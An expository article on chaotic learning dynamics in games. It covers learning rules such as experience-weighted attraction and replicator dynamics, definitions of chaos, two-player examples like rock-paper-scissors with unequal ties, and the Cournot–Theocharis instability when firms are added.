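# Chaotic dynamics in games with many players, and the use of two-player models of negotiation

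## Games, learning rules and what chaos means

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what one party gains depends on what the others do. Much of it concerns equilibria, states that nobody has a reason to leave. A smaller literature, with roots in economics, evolutionary biology and statistical physics, studies what happens before players reach equilibrium, when the same players meet repeatedly and each keeps adjusting to the others. Their behaviour may settle, cycle, or wander without ever repeating itself. One kind of wandering is chaos, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, even someone who knows every rule of the system.

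This section considers whether adding players makes behaviour in a game unpredictable and, if so, whether that is a reason to model two players at a time. Published results on the first question differ. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied games with randomly drawn payoffs and found that the range of conditions under which learning reliably settles on a single outcome shrinks away as the number of players grows. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026), which deals with many players who have only two actions each, concludes that chaos appears to be the norm across a variety of competitive games. But Hussain (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, proved that learning converges in certain games on networks under conditions that do not involve the total number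 of players. These results don't contradict one another, because the games differ, but comparing them requires a common vocabulary.

### Games and equilibria

A game has n players, each with k actions to choose from, and a rule that assigns every player a payoff for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match and Column wins if they differ. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is Row's payoff.

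| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If Row shows heads, Column's best reply (the action with the highest payoff, given what the other player does) is tails. Row's best reply to tails is tails, Column's best reply to that is heads, and the cycle repeats. Whichever pair of actions they choose, one player would gain by switching. The players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a list of probabilities, one for each action. If both show heads half the time, neither can do better than break even on average by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium is pure if nobody randomises and mixed if somebody does.

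If the payoffs change so that both players win when the coins match and both lose when they differ, the result is a coordination game with three equilibria: both show heads, both show tails, or both toss a fair coin. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which will occur, a situation known as indeterminacy. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) sorted all games with two players and two actions by their equilibria. Apart from borderline ties, each game has two pure equilibria and one mixed (coordination games and their mirror images), a single mixed equilibrium (like matching pennies), or a single pure one.

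In bigger games, players probably could not find an equilibrium by thought alone. Sanders and colleagues point out that such games typically have many Nash equilibria, and that the time the best known algorithms need to find even one grows exponentially with the size of the game. So it makes sense to ask where trial and error leads instead.

### One formula for learning

A learning rule is a formula by which a player changes strategy in the light of past payoffs. Most of the rules in this literature are relatives of experience-weighted attraction, which the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho proposed in 1999 as a description of how people play games in the laboratory. In its stripped-down form, each player keeps a score Q for every action and updates it after each round:

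Qᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t)

Here uᵢ(t) is the average payoff that action i earns against the mixed strategies the others are currently using, whether or not the player actually chose i. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the memory loss. With α = 0 every past round counts equally, and with α = 1 only the latest round counts, as Galla and Farmer explain in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011). The scores then determine the probabilities:

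xᵢ(t) = exp(β Qᵢ(t)) / Σⱼ exp(β Qⱼ(t))

The number β is the intensity of choice. At β = 0 the player ignores the scores and picks at random, so a low β means a lot of exploration. When β is large, the player almost always picks the action with the top score.

Where play comes to rest depends on the ratio α/β, which Pangallo and colleagues call "irrationality". Suppose Column shows heads 60% of the time in matching pennies. Heads then earns Row an average of 0.2 a round, and tails loses 0.2. If Column kept this up, each of Row's scores would level off at u/α, where what the score loses each round equals what it gains. Take β = 1. With α = 1, the scores differ by 0.4, and Row shows heads about 60% of the time. With α = 0.1, which gives Row a longer memory, they differ by 4, and Row shows heads 98% of the time. Column will not keep this up, because a Row player who almost always shows heads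 is easy to beat. When both players react this strongly to each other, they tend to overshoot.

The formula is an idealisation in which players respond to one another's probabilities rather than to the individual moves drawn from them, as if they played many rounds between updates. Pangallo and colleagues relaxed this assumption and found that noise mostly blurs the dynamics without changing their overall form, while Sanders and colleagues expect noise, if anything, to make irregular motion more common. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, report from the experimental literature that large intensities of choice are common, sometimes in double digits, and that memory loss is reliably positive but varies widely from game to game. The troublesome end of the range therefore can't be dismissed as unrealistic.

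Substituting one equation into the other removes the scores altogether:

xᵢ(t+1) is proportional to xᵢ(t)^(1 − α) × exp(β uᵢ(t))

Several well-known learning rules are special cases of this formula. With α = 0, the player multiplies each probability by exp(β uᵢ) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, which computer scientists call multiplicative weights. With α = 1, the player gives a softened best reply to the last round, which becomes an exact best reply as β goes to infinity. The full version of experience-weighted attraction also includes fictitious play, in which players best-reply to everything their opponents have done so far (*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, 2017).

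Replicator dynamics comes from multiplicative weights by making the steps very small. For small β, the factor exp(β uᵢ), after rescaling, is close to 1 + β(uᵢ − ū), where ū is the player's average payoff over all actions. Measuring time in units of β gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

Biologists also use this equation, the replicator equation, to model a population in which types that do better than average become more common. *Game Manipulators* (2023) writes it out for two players and describes it as the continuous limit of multiplicative weights. The two behave differently in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) recounts that strategies under the replicator equation keep returning close to where they started, whereas under multiplicative weights with a fixed step they drift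 to the edge of the strategy space and fluctuate there irregularly.

If memory loss stays in the picture while the steps shrink, the equation gains a term:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [uᵢ − ū − (α/β)(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)]

Sato and Crutchfield, in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived equations of this type from a model of reinforcement learners. The logarithm of a small probability is large and negative, so the new term acts as friction, pushing the probabilities of rarely used actions back up towards an even mixture. When α is zero, the equation reduces to the ordinary replicator equation, as *Sato-Crutchfield formulation for some Evolutionary Games* notes.

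Q-learning, a standard method in machine learning, keeps its score as a running average, (1 − α)Q + αu, so new payoffs enter with weight α instead of 1. This only rescales the scores, so a Q-learner with intensity β behaves like the formula above with intensity αβ. Practical Q-learning updates only the action just taken, but the mathematical treatments average over these updates. A Q-learner who keeps exploring comes to rest at a quantal response equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone's probabilities follow the exponential rule given everyone else's. Hussain showed that any such point is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

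### What counts as chaos

Run the same game twice, from starting probabilities that differ by a tiny amount δ(0), and track the gap. If on average it behaves like

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) × exp(λt)

then λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two almost identical starting points separate. More carefully, it is the long-run value of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ(0)) for a gap so small that it remains small throughout. If λ is negative, errors die out.

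Suppose λ = 0.1 per round and an analyst knows the starting probabilities to within 0.1%. The error grows by a factor of about 1.105 each round, so after ln(1000)/0.1 ≈ 69 rounds it would be a thousand times larger, or 100%, and the forecast would be useless. In practice the growth levels off a little earlier, because two probabilities can't differ by more than one. Knowing the starting probabilities a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 69 rounds.

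From here on, unless another definition is named, chaos means bounded motion that never repeats and in which tiny initial differences grow exponentially. This excludes stable fixed points, where nothing moves and small disturbances fade, and cycles, where the players return to the same probabilities at regular intervals. The standard example of a cycle is matching pennies under the replicator equation, which Czechowski and Piliouras (2023) use in one of their examples in *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning*. The two players' probabilities circle the equilibrium on a closed loop, never reaching it and repeating the same path every lap. Two nearby starting points lie on neighbouring loops with slightly different lap times, so they drift apart at a steady pace rather than exponentially. A gap of 0.1% that widens by its original size every round is only 7% after 69 rounds.

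Neither a failure to converge nor an unstable equilibrium is enough to establish chaos. Hunt and Ott (2015), in *Defining Chaos*, point out that a fixed point which repels everything near it has a positive Lyapunov exponent but is not considered chaotic. A pencil balanced on its tip, for example, is sensitive to the smallest nudge, but it falls over once and then lies still. They regard a positive exponent as a good working test of chaos for bounded sets that attract the motion around them. They also acknowledge that chaos still has no generally accepted definition, and propose one based on how fast small volumes expand compared with how fast trajectories escape.

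Theorems about games do not all use the same definition of chaos. Many concern Li–Yorke chaos, named after Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, who introduced the word to mathematics in 1975. It requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the trajectories from any two of them come arbitrarily close together infinitely often and also move a fixed distance apart infinitely often. A continuous rule that updates a single number between 0 and 1 in discrete steps is Li–Yorke chaotic if some starting point returns to itself after exactly three steps. *Recent development of chaos theory in topological dynamics* (2015) sets out this theorem and notes that some Li–Yorke chaotic rules have zero topological entropy, which is the exponential growth rate of the number of distinguishable trajectories. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) treats positive topological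 entropy as an essential criterion of chaos, alongside the Li–Yorke one.

A more practical worry is that play may almost never reach the chaotic set. Hunt and Ott construct a simple rule that has a chaotic set, but nearly every starting point ends up at an ordinary stable fixed point. Proving that chaos exists in a game therefore doesn't show that typical play is chaotic. Cheung and Tao use another definition of chaos, exponential separation of the players' cumulative payoffs. Without memory loss, those totals can grow without limit, so their results don't automatically carry over to the probabilities with which people act.

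Indeterminacy is a different problem again. Let two players with long memories learn the coordination game above. They end up at both heads or both tails, and which one depends on where they began. Someone who knows the starting point can predict the outcome, and a small error does no harm unless the start lies close to the dividing line. What is missing is a reason, in the payoffs alone, to expect one equilibrium over the other. Sanders and colleagues found both phenomena in their random games: many stable fixed points where the players' interests align and memory is long, and chaos where interests conflict and memory is long. Their headline that more players make a *unique* equilibrium less likely covers the two together, which is easy to miss. (The "chaos theorem" of voting theory, despite its name, is about where a series of majority votes can lead and not about the growth of errors.)

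### Counting dimensions

More players make room for chaos in one simple sense, by adding dimensions to the space of possible states. A player with k actions can choose k − 1 probabilities freely, since all k must sum to one. The state of a game with n such players is therefore a point in a space of n(k − 1) dimensions. With two actions each, two players move in a square and three players move in a cube. Ten players with ten actions each move in a space of 90 dimensions.

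Chaos in smooth, continuous-time motion requires at least three dimensions. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a bounded trajectory in the plane must settle toward a rest point, a closed loop, or a chain of paths linking rest points, provided the equations have finitely many rest points and do not change over time. Two trajectories can never cross, because the state at any moment fixes the whole future. In a plane, a closed loop separates inside from outside, and a trajectory that has begun to spiral can only continue inward or outward. In three dimensions, a trajectory can pass over or under its earlier path, so it can keep folding back without meeting itself.

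Play between two players with two actions each cannot be chaotic in continuous time, whatever their payoffs. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) proved in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* that Q-learners with any exploration at all always converge to a rest point, so even the loops of matching pennies disappear. These results don't apply to players who update in discrete rounds, because a jump can land on the far side of a loop, and chaos does occur in discrete-time games of this size.

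The obstacle disappears with a third player. The usual example comes from *Persistent Strange attractors in 3D Polymatrix Replicators* (2021), in which Peixe and Rodrigues studied a family of replicator equations in a cube, representing three players with two actions each. They combined proofs with computation to show that systems arbitrarily close to theirs contain strange attractors, which are chaotic sets that draw in nearby trajectories. Czechowski and Piliouras simulated one member of the family and saw it approach such a set.

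In the example's equations, the advantage of an action depends partly on how often the participant's own side already uses it. This makes sense if each "player" is a large population whose members also meet one another, but not if the players are three individuals, who never play against themselves. With three individuals and no memory loss, the replicator equation preserves volume when written in terms of log-odds, so nothing in the interior of the cube can attract a whole neighbourhood. The system still has enough dimensions for chaos, but it cannot have a strange attractor of that kind.

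Having enough dimensions makes chaos possible but does not guarantee it. The dynamics of ordinary two-player rock-paper-scissors have four dimensions, one more than the minimum for chaos, but *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) reports no chaos there under the replicator equation. Chaos requires different payoffs or another player.

### What it means to restrict a model to pairs

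The proposal to "model two players at a time" can mean quite different things, and evidence for one version often does not support another.

The simplest model has only two players, such as two countries negotiating over trade while everyone else's behaviour is held constant. If each country has k possible actions, the model has 2(k − 1) dimensions, and it leaves out whatever a third party would add to the dynamics. If a third party exists in reality and also adapts, stable behaviour in the model is little evidence that the real negotiation will be stable.

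In a pairwise game, also called a polymatrix game, each of the n players has k actions and receives the sum of their payoffs from separate two-player games. With ten players and ten actions each, a general game needs a hundred billion payoff numbers (n × kⁿ), while a pairwise game with a separate table for every pair needs only 9,000 (n(n − 1) × k²). However, one opponent's effect on a player can't depend on what another opponent does. For instance, a project that succeeds only if all three partners contribute can't be written as a pairwise game. The number of dimensions is still n(k − 1), so pairwise structure does not by itself rule out chaos. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* found chaotic motion in simulations of three players in a triangle, each playing ordinary rock-paper-scissors with both neighbours. None of these two-player games is chaotic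 when played alone.

Another practice is to break a many-party negotiation into two-party deals. Ten parties, for example, form 45 possible pairs, and each pair can bargain separately. However, a deal between two parties can change what a third stands to gain, and therefore what terms it will accept from either of them. The parties may not be following a learning rule at all, so Lyapunov exponents may not apply. Whether the separate deals produce an outcome everyone can accept is a question about equilibria, specifically how many exist and whom they leave out. A two-player model in which learning is not chaotic does not answer that question.

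## Chaos with only two players

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors becomes chaotic when a third player joins, as the triangle simulations in *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* showed, but a small change to the payoffs makes it chaotic with only two. Chaos is also common in two-player games when both players have dozens of actions to choose from.

### Rock-paper-scissors with unequal ties

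In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) changed only the payoffs for a tie in rock-paper-scissors. A win is still worth 1 and a loss −1, but in a tie one player receives εx and the other εy, both between −1 and 1. Their example is two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, with an audience that prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show the same kind of programme and viewers think one company makes it better, that company gets the higher payoff. The game is zero-sum when εx = −εy = ε. Its only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time.

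Both players learn by the replicator equation, so they have perfect memory and adjust in very small steps. For the first player's probability of rock, with ū again the average payoff over all actions, this gives

dx(rock)/dt = x(rock) × [εx y(rock) − y(paper) + y(scissors) − ū]

and the other five equations have the same form.

In the zero-sum version, the equations keep the product of all six probabilities, three for each player, constant. The product is largest at the equilibrium (1/729) and zero when anyone drops an action, so play that starts anywhere else can neither reach the equilibrium nor drop an action entirely. Holding the product constant also reduces the game's four dimensions to three, the minimum for chaos in continuous time. In simulations with ε = 0, each path stayed on a doughnut-shaped surface, which rules out chaos. With ε above zero, some of these surfaces broke up and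 the paths wandered through a larger region.

To check that the wandering was chaotic, Sato and colleagues computed Lyapunov exponents from several starting points. The first player always began with rock half the time, but the share of paper varied from 1% to 5%, with scissors making up the rest. The second player always began with half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. These are the largest exponents, per unit of time in the replicator equation:

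| | 1% paper | 2% paper | 3% paper | 4% paper | 5% paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ε = 0** | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| **ε = 0.25** | 0.0490 | 0.0353 | 0.0166 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| **ε = 0.5** | 0.0616 | 0.0350 | 0.0281 | 0.0121 | 0.0002 |

The exact exponents for ε = 0 are zero, so the top row shows roughly how large the numerical error is. Seven of the other ten values are far above it, and the remaining three come from starting points that lead to regular motion. An exponent of 0.049 means that a small error grows a thousandfold in about 140 units of time, which is 1,400 rounds for players with β = 0.1. Chaotic and regular paths are so finely interwoven that nobody can tell in advance which kind will follow from an arbitrary starting point.

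The overall pattern of play is easier to learn than any single path. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) describes an attempt to recover the equations of the game with ε = 0.25 from limited data. Although the game is chaotic, cross-sections through the paths of the recovered system looked almost the same as those of the true system.

When the payoffs for ties don't sum to zero, the product of probabilities is no longer constant and play drifts towards the edges. If the sum is negative (Sato and colleagues used −0.1 and 0.05), each player cycles through playing almost only rock, then paper, then scissors, and spends steadily longer on each. If the sum is positive (0.1 and −0.05), these periods still lengthen on average, but irregularly. Sato and colleagues describe this as a chaotic transient that never ends, but they gave Lyapunov exponents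 only for the zero-sum game, so the evidence for chaos is weaker here.

The zero-sum game is chaotic only if the players have perfect memory. When the equations include the friction term for memory loss, the product of the six probabilities rises whenever either player's mixture is uneven, until play reaches the equilibrium. Players in experiments do forget, so two people who played this game and adjusted in small steps should eventually settle at the equilibrium. In general, though, learners who forget can still end up in limit cycles or chaos, as Sato and Crutchfield reported in *Coupled Replicator Equations*.

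Sato and colleagues think that chaos deserves more attention than regular cycles. Anyone who can extrapolate even crudely can exploit an opponent whose strategy moves in a regular cycle, so the players in a model that predicts such cycles are probably too simple. Chaotic play is much harder to extrapolate. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at a Nash equilibrium or in chaos. Their own game is not a very good example of this, because by their estimate the data needed to forecast an opponent become enormous only above about five dimensions, and the game has four.

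### A population that meets in pairs

The philosopher Brian Skyrms had found chaos in pairwise contests ten years earlier, in a large population rather than between two fixed individuals. Members of the population meet at random in pairs, each using one of several strategies, and strategies that earn more than the average become more common. With three strategies, the state of the population is a point in a triangle, so the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules out chaos. With four, it is a point in a tetrahedron, where Skyrms's simulations produced a strange attractor.

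Every payoff in this model comes from a contest between two individuals, and a single table of 16 numbers describes all the contests. The shares of the population using each strategy change chaotically over time. Someone could learn the whole payoff table by studying each contest separately, but would also have to work out how the shares change to see the chaos.

Sato and colleagues point out that the same equation describes two players only if both must use the same strategy. Members of the population also meet others using their own strategy. This allows a strange attractor for the same reason as in Peixe and Rodrigues's three-population example.

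### Two actions each, in discrete rounds

Two players with two actions each cannot be chaotic in continuous time, but they can be if they update in rounds, because they can overshoot. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, simplified the learning formula by working with the logarithms of odds. Let a be half the logarithm of Row's odds of showing heads, and b the same for Column, so that both are zero when the players toss fair coins. For matching pennies, their equations become

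a(t+1) = (1 − α) a(t) + β tanh b(t)

b(t+1) = (1 − α) b(t) − β tanh a(t)

The term tanh b is Column's probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and for small b it is close to b. Near the equilibrium, each round therefore rotates the point (a, b) about the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by √((1 − α)² + β²). Play spirals inwards if this factor is below one, which means β² < α(2 − α). For example, β must be below 0.44 when α = 0.1 and below 0.14 when α = 0.01. With perfect memory, no positive β satisfies the condition.

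The effect of a long memory on stability depends on how players use it. If their scores are running averages, in which a new payoff has weight α, the condition changes to β² < (2 − α)/α. The limit on β is then 4.4 for α = 0.1 and 14 for α = 0.01, so longer memory makes play more stable. A player who averages payoffs over a long history hardly reacts to the latest round, while one who adds them up reacts strongly to the large differences in score that accumulate. Pangallo and colleagues also studied rules between averaging and adding, and found that for some values of β both very long and very short memories prevent convergence.

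In the 2017 version of the work, Pangallo and colleagues simulated games in which best replies cycle, as in matching pennies. Fast learners commonly failed to converge in these games, falling into either limit cycles, which are not chaotic, or low-dimensional chaos. In the other two classes, coordination games and games with a single pure equilibrium, fast learners usually went straight to a pure equilibrium.

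The chaos in these small games looks almost cyclical, so an observant player could probably spot the pattern and profit from it. Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that watching for patterns takes effort, and that players who try to forecast one another can easily produce complicated dynamics too. They also propose testing whether people's moves stay correlated with their own earlier moves for longer, as they should if people are cycling instead of settling on a mixed equilibrium.

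### Why errors grow in the accumulated scores

With perfect memory, the equations for matching pennies also show how quickly uncertainty grows. Take a small patch of starting points in the plane of a and b. One round of multiplicative weights multiplies its area by

1 + 16β² x(1 − x) y(1 − y)

where x and y are the two players' probabilities of heads. This is greater than one as long as both players still randomise. At the even mixture with β = 0.1 it is 1.01, so the area doubles in about 70 rounds.

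In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved that the same happens in nontrivial zero-sum games with any number of actions when the steps are small. Their proof concerns the space of accumulated payoffs, where each coordinate is the total payoff of one action.

Expansion implies sensitivity. A patch of starting points that keeps doubling in volume can't stay inside a small ball, so some of its points must move far apart, however close together they began. In d dimensions, the width of the patch grows at least as fast as the d-th root of its volume, so exponential growth in volume forces exponential growth in distance, though possibly at a slower rate. Sensitivity can also occur without expansion. The replicator equation in Sato and colleagues' game preserves volume (in log-odds) but is still chaotic, because a patch can stretch in one direction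 while it thins in another.

A small gap doubles within at most the order of 1/β² rounds. Halving the step size quadruples this bound but doesn't remove the expansion. Cheung and Piliouras proved the same for networks of zero-sum games with any number of players, so this source of unpredictability already exists with two players.

Areas shrink in coordination games. When both players in the example want the coins to match, the factor becomes one *minus* the same term. Cheung and Tao used this contrast to analyze two-player games in general. Any such game is the sum of a coordination part, in which both players receive the average of their two payoffs, and a zero-sum part, which holds the remainder. If an outcome pays Row 5 and Column 1, the coordination part pays each of them 3, and the zero-sum part pays Row 2 and Column −2. The zero-sum part expands volume, the coordination part contracts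 it, and the two effects add to leading order in the step size.

Their result covers games in which the zero-sum part outweighs the coordination part almost everywhere in the space of scores, once they set aside payments that depend on only one player's action. Drawing payoffs at random gives such a game with positive probability, so these games are not rare exceptions. Changing the learning rule doesn't necessarily help either. "Optimistic" multiplicative weights counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before, as a crude forecast of the next round. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) showed that this rule expands volume in coordination games instead.

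### Scores, play and averages

Chaotic scores need not produce chaotic behaviour. Suppose that in matching pennies Column must also pay Row 3 every time Row shows heads. The game is still zero-sum, but heads is now always better for Row, so Row learns to show heads, Column learns to show tails, and play settles down completely. The payment depends only on Row's action, so the formula for the growth in area is unchanged and the game is still chaotic under the theorem. In practice, though, the expansion fades out, because the growth factor approaches one as the players stop randomising.

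Exponential growth can't continue forever in these systems, because a score changes by at most a fixed amount in each round. In the long run, the volume of a patch can grow only as fast as a power of time. Cheung and Tao argue that if every path that starts near a mixed equilibrium stayed in the region where expansion is strong, the volume would have to grow exponentially forever. Some starting points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium must therefore lead away from it. This proves that the equilibrium is unstable, which is a weaker result than chaos. Cheung and Tao acknowledge in a footnote that their definition of chaos even includes the equation dx/dt = x, whose solution is plain exponential growth.

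In zero-sum games, average behaviour can also be predictable when daily behaviour isn't. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned per round by always playing the best single action in hindsight. Suppose Row earned v per round on average and neither player's regret is more than r. Then no action would have earned Row more than v + r against Column's average mixture, and no action would have earned Column more than −v + r against Row's. If both players adopted their average mixtures, neither could gain more than 2r by switching. The averages are therefore close to a Nash equilibrium when regret is small, as it is under multiplicative weights with small steps.

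In Sato and colleagues' zero-sum game, players earn the equilibrium payoff on average, whichever path play follows. But payoffs on individual steps vary more than they do at the equilibrium, so a player who dislikes risk would prefer the equilibrium. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes. The moderate average is less reassuring to people who live through only one swing than to people who live through many.

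Low regret hardly limits how complicated the path can be. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, showed that learners using the replicator equation can effectively reproduce the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos, while achieving no regret. The link from low regret to equilibrium also doesn't hold when the game isn't zero-sum. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts the zero-sum case with a model in which agents share common resources, as in some traffic models, and chaotic play leaves them worse off than at equilibrium, even on average.

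### Two players with many actions

All these games are small, and some were designed to illustrate a point. To find out how typical complicated learning is, Galla and Farmer drew the payoffs of two-player games at random in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*. Each player had k = 50 actions, so the learning dynamics had 98 dimensions. For every pair of actions, they drew the two players' payoffs from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/k. The competition parameter Γ is the correlation between these two payoffs. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, at Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated, and at Γ = 1 they are identical. The payoffs stayed fixed while the players learned by the formula with α and β, where β was set to 0.01.

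The final 2013 version of *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* distinguishes three kinds of outcome. When players forget quickly relative to their intensity of choice (high α/β), play converges to a unique fixed point. When they forget slowly and their interests tend to align (positive Γ), play has a huge number of stable fixed points, so the outcome is indeterminate rather than chaotic. When they forget slowly and Γ is zero or moderately negative, play tends to follow limit cycles or chaotic attractors.

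More conflict doesn't always mean more chaos. In the earlier version, which covers only zero and negative correlations, learning was most stable close to Γ = −1 and least stable close to Γ = 0. This fits zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, where any forgetting brings continuous learning to rest. However, the most complicated chaos appeared around Γ = −0.6 with very long memories, and Galla and Farmer say they don't understand why.

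They also calculated the boundary between stable and unstable learning for games with infinitely many actions and very small steps. For a given Γ, this boundary depends only on the ratio α/β. Simulations with finite numbers of actions agreed well with the calculation.

To measure how complicated the chaos was, Galla and Farmer estimated the dimension of each attractor from its Lyapunov exponents. The method adds up the exponents, starting with the largest, and counts one dimension for each as long as the total stays positive. It then adds a fraction, which is the total divided by the size of the next exponent. With exponents of 0.2, 0 and −0.5, the first two count as two dimensions and add up to 0.2, which is two fifths of 0.5, so the dimension is 2.4. In the random games the dimension could be very high, and it tended to increase with the number of actions. Galla and Farmer couldn't tell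 whether it would level off. Their estimates are least reliable where the chaos is most complicated, because only a small fraction of those runs gave a stable estimate within a million rounds, and they left out the rest.

In high-dimensional play, the probability of an action can vary widely over time. In the most extreme example, an action was sometimes very likely but went through long periods in which its probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷². The two players' total payoff changed little for long stretches and then fluctuated widely in bursts, and large changes were much more frequent than in a normal distribution. (In an exactly zero-sum game, the total can't change.) Galla and Farmer compare this to the clustered volatility of financial markets, and suggest that such bursts may be a general property of complicated games. That is possible given the resemblance, but many other mechanisms produce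 bursts, and a model with two players and fixed payoffs is very different from a market.

Galla and Farmer also conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable. A careful observer could learn to predict an opponent whose play follows a low-dimensional attractor, but on a high-dimensional one, past situations almost never recur closely enough to help predict the next move. If they are right, no method of learning from past play would do better. However, they tested only one family of learning rules, and the 2013 abstract limits its conclusion to "at least for some learning algorithms".

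It is unclear whether people learn in the chaotic range. Galla and Farmer used pooled data from laboratory experiments to estimate a ratio α/β of about 0.03, which could be low enough for chaos in games that aren't zero-sum. But the ratio varied considerably between games and depends on the units used to measure payoffs. The experiments also gave people only a few actions to choose from, while the theory is about games with very many. Galla and Farmer expected that their approach could extend to more than two players, which Sanders and colleagues later confirmed.

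## Firms choosing output: how adding firms breaks stability

The oldest result in which extra players destabilise a game comes from economics and can be derived in two lines of algebra. In 1838 Augustin Cournot described a market in which a few firms sell the same product. Each firm decides how much to make, and the price falls as total output rises. Each player's action in this game is a quantity instead of a choice from a list.

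Suppose the price is 100 − Q, where Q is the total output of all n firms, and every unit costs 10 to make. If a firm's rivals make R units between them, the firm earns q(90 − R − q) from making q units itself. Its profit is highest at

q = (90 − R)/2

so for each extra unit its rivals make, it does best to make half a unit less. At equilibrium every firm makes 90/(n + 1).

Cournot's firms adjust in rounds, each giving its best reply to what its rivals made in the round before. This is the extreme case of the learning formula, with α = 1 and infinite β. Suppose every firm starts a distance d above equilibrium. Each one sees its n − 1 rivals overshooting by (n − 1)d in total and cuts its own output by half of that. The new deviation is

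−(n − 1)/2 × d

The factor is −½ for two firms, −1 for three and −1.5 for four. If each firm starts one unit below equilibrium, its output changes as follows:

| | Equilibrium | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two firms** | 30 | 29 | 30.5 | 29.75 | 30.13 | 29.94 |
| **Three firms** | 22.5 | 21.5 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| **Four firms** | 18 | 17 | 19.5 | 15.75 | 21.38 | 12.94 |

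With two firms, output converges to the equilibrium. With three it oscillates forever, and with four or more it moves further from the equilibrium each round. The economist Reghinos Theocharis published this result in 1960, and economists still call it the Theocharis problem, although Puu (2006) points out that Tord Palander had made the argument some 20 years earlier. Palander's version, in Swedish, was also more general. The equilibrium is stable if the slope of a firm's best reply (here −½), multiplied by the number of rivals, is less than one in absolute value.

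Only errors in total output grow, because differences between firms' outputs halve every round, however many firms there are. For example, if four firms make 10, 26, 18 and 18, their total is already at its equilibrium of 72, and their next outputs are 14, 22, 18 and 18.

### Instability without chaos

The swings in output stop growing when outputs reach zero. In the four-firm example, each firm's output goes on to 25.6, 6.6 and 35.1. The next best reply would be negative, so all four firms produce nothing. Each then sees an empty market and produces 45 units, the monopoly output. Together they produce 180 units, but buyers would take only 100 even if they were free, so all four firms stop producing again and the cycle repeats.

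Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz proved in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered* that with more than four identical firms, play ends in this cycle from every starting point except those with exactly the right total output. A randomly chosen starting point has zero probability of being one of these exceptions.

None of this behavior is chaotic. Errors near the four-firm equilibrium grow exponentially, with a Lyapunov exponent of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 per round, but this shows only that the equilibrium is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip. In the cycle, small errors vanish immediately, because a firm whose rivals produced 130 or 140 units instead of 135 would still produce nothing in the next round.

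Unequal costs don't change this. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* that when price falls linearly with total output and each firm has its own constant unit cost, simultaneous best replies always lead to an equilibrium or a two-round cycle.

But the outcome can depend on the starting point, a dependence closer to indeterminacy than to chaos. In an example from Cánovas and colleagues, rescaled to the market above, two firms have unit costs of 70 and two have unit costs of 40. If they start at outputs of 10, 10, 20 and 20, the high-cost firms drop out and the low-cost firms settle at 20 each. If the first firm starts at 40 instead, all four end up repeatedly halting and resuming production together.

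Real firms would probably notice if they were flooding a market in one round and abandoning it in the next. Cánovas and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that any firm could profit by getting out of step with the others. So the result is better read as evidence that a naive forecast fails when there are many rivals than as a prediction of what markets do.

### When a third firm enters

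Another example from Cánovas and colleagues, again rescaled, is directly relevant to whether a two-player model is good enough. Two firms with unit costs of 50 and 60 settle at outputs of 20 and 10, with a price of 70. A third firm then tries to enter. If its cost is 75, it can't make a profit and leaves. If its cost is 25, it drives out the firm with a cost of 60, and the market settles with the two remaining firms. If its cost is 65, it stays, and total output alternates between 30 and 32.5 forever.

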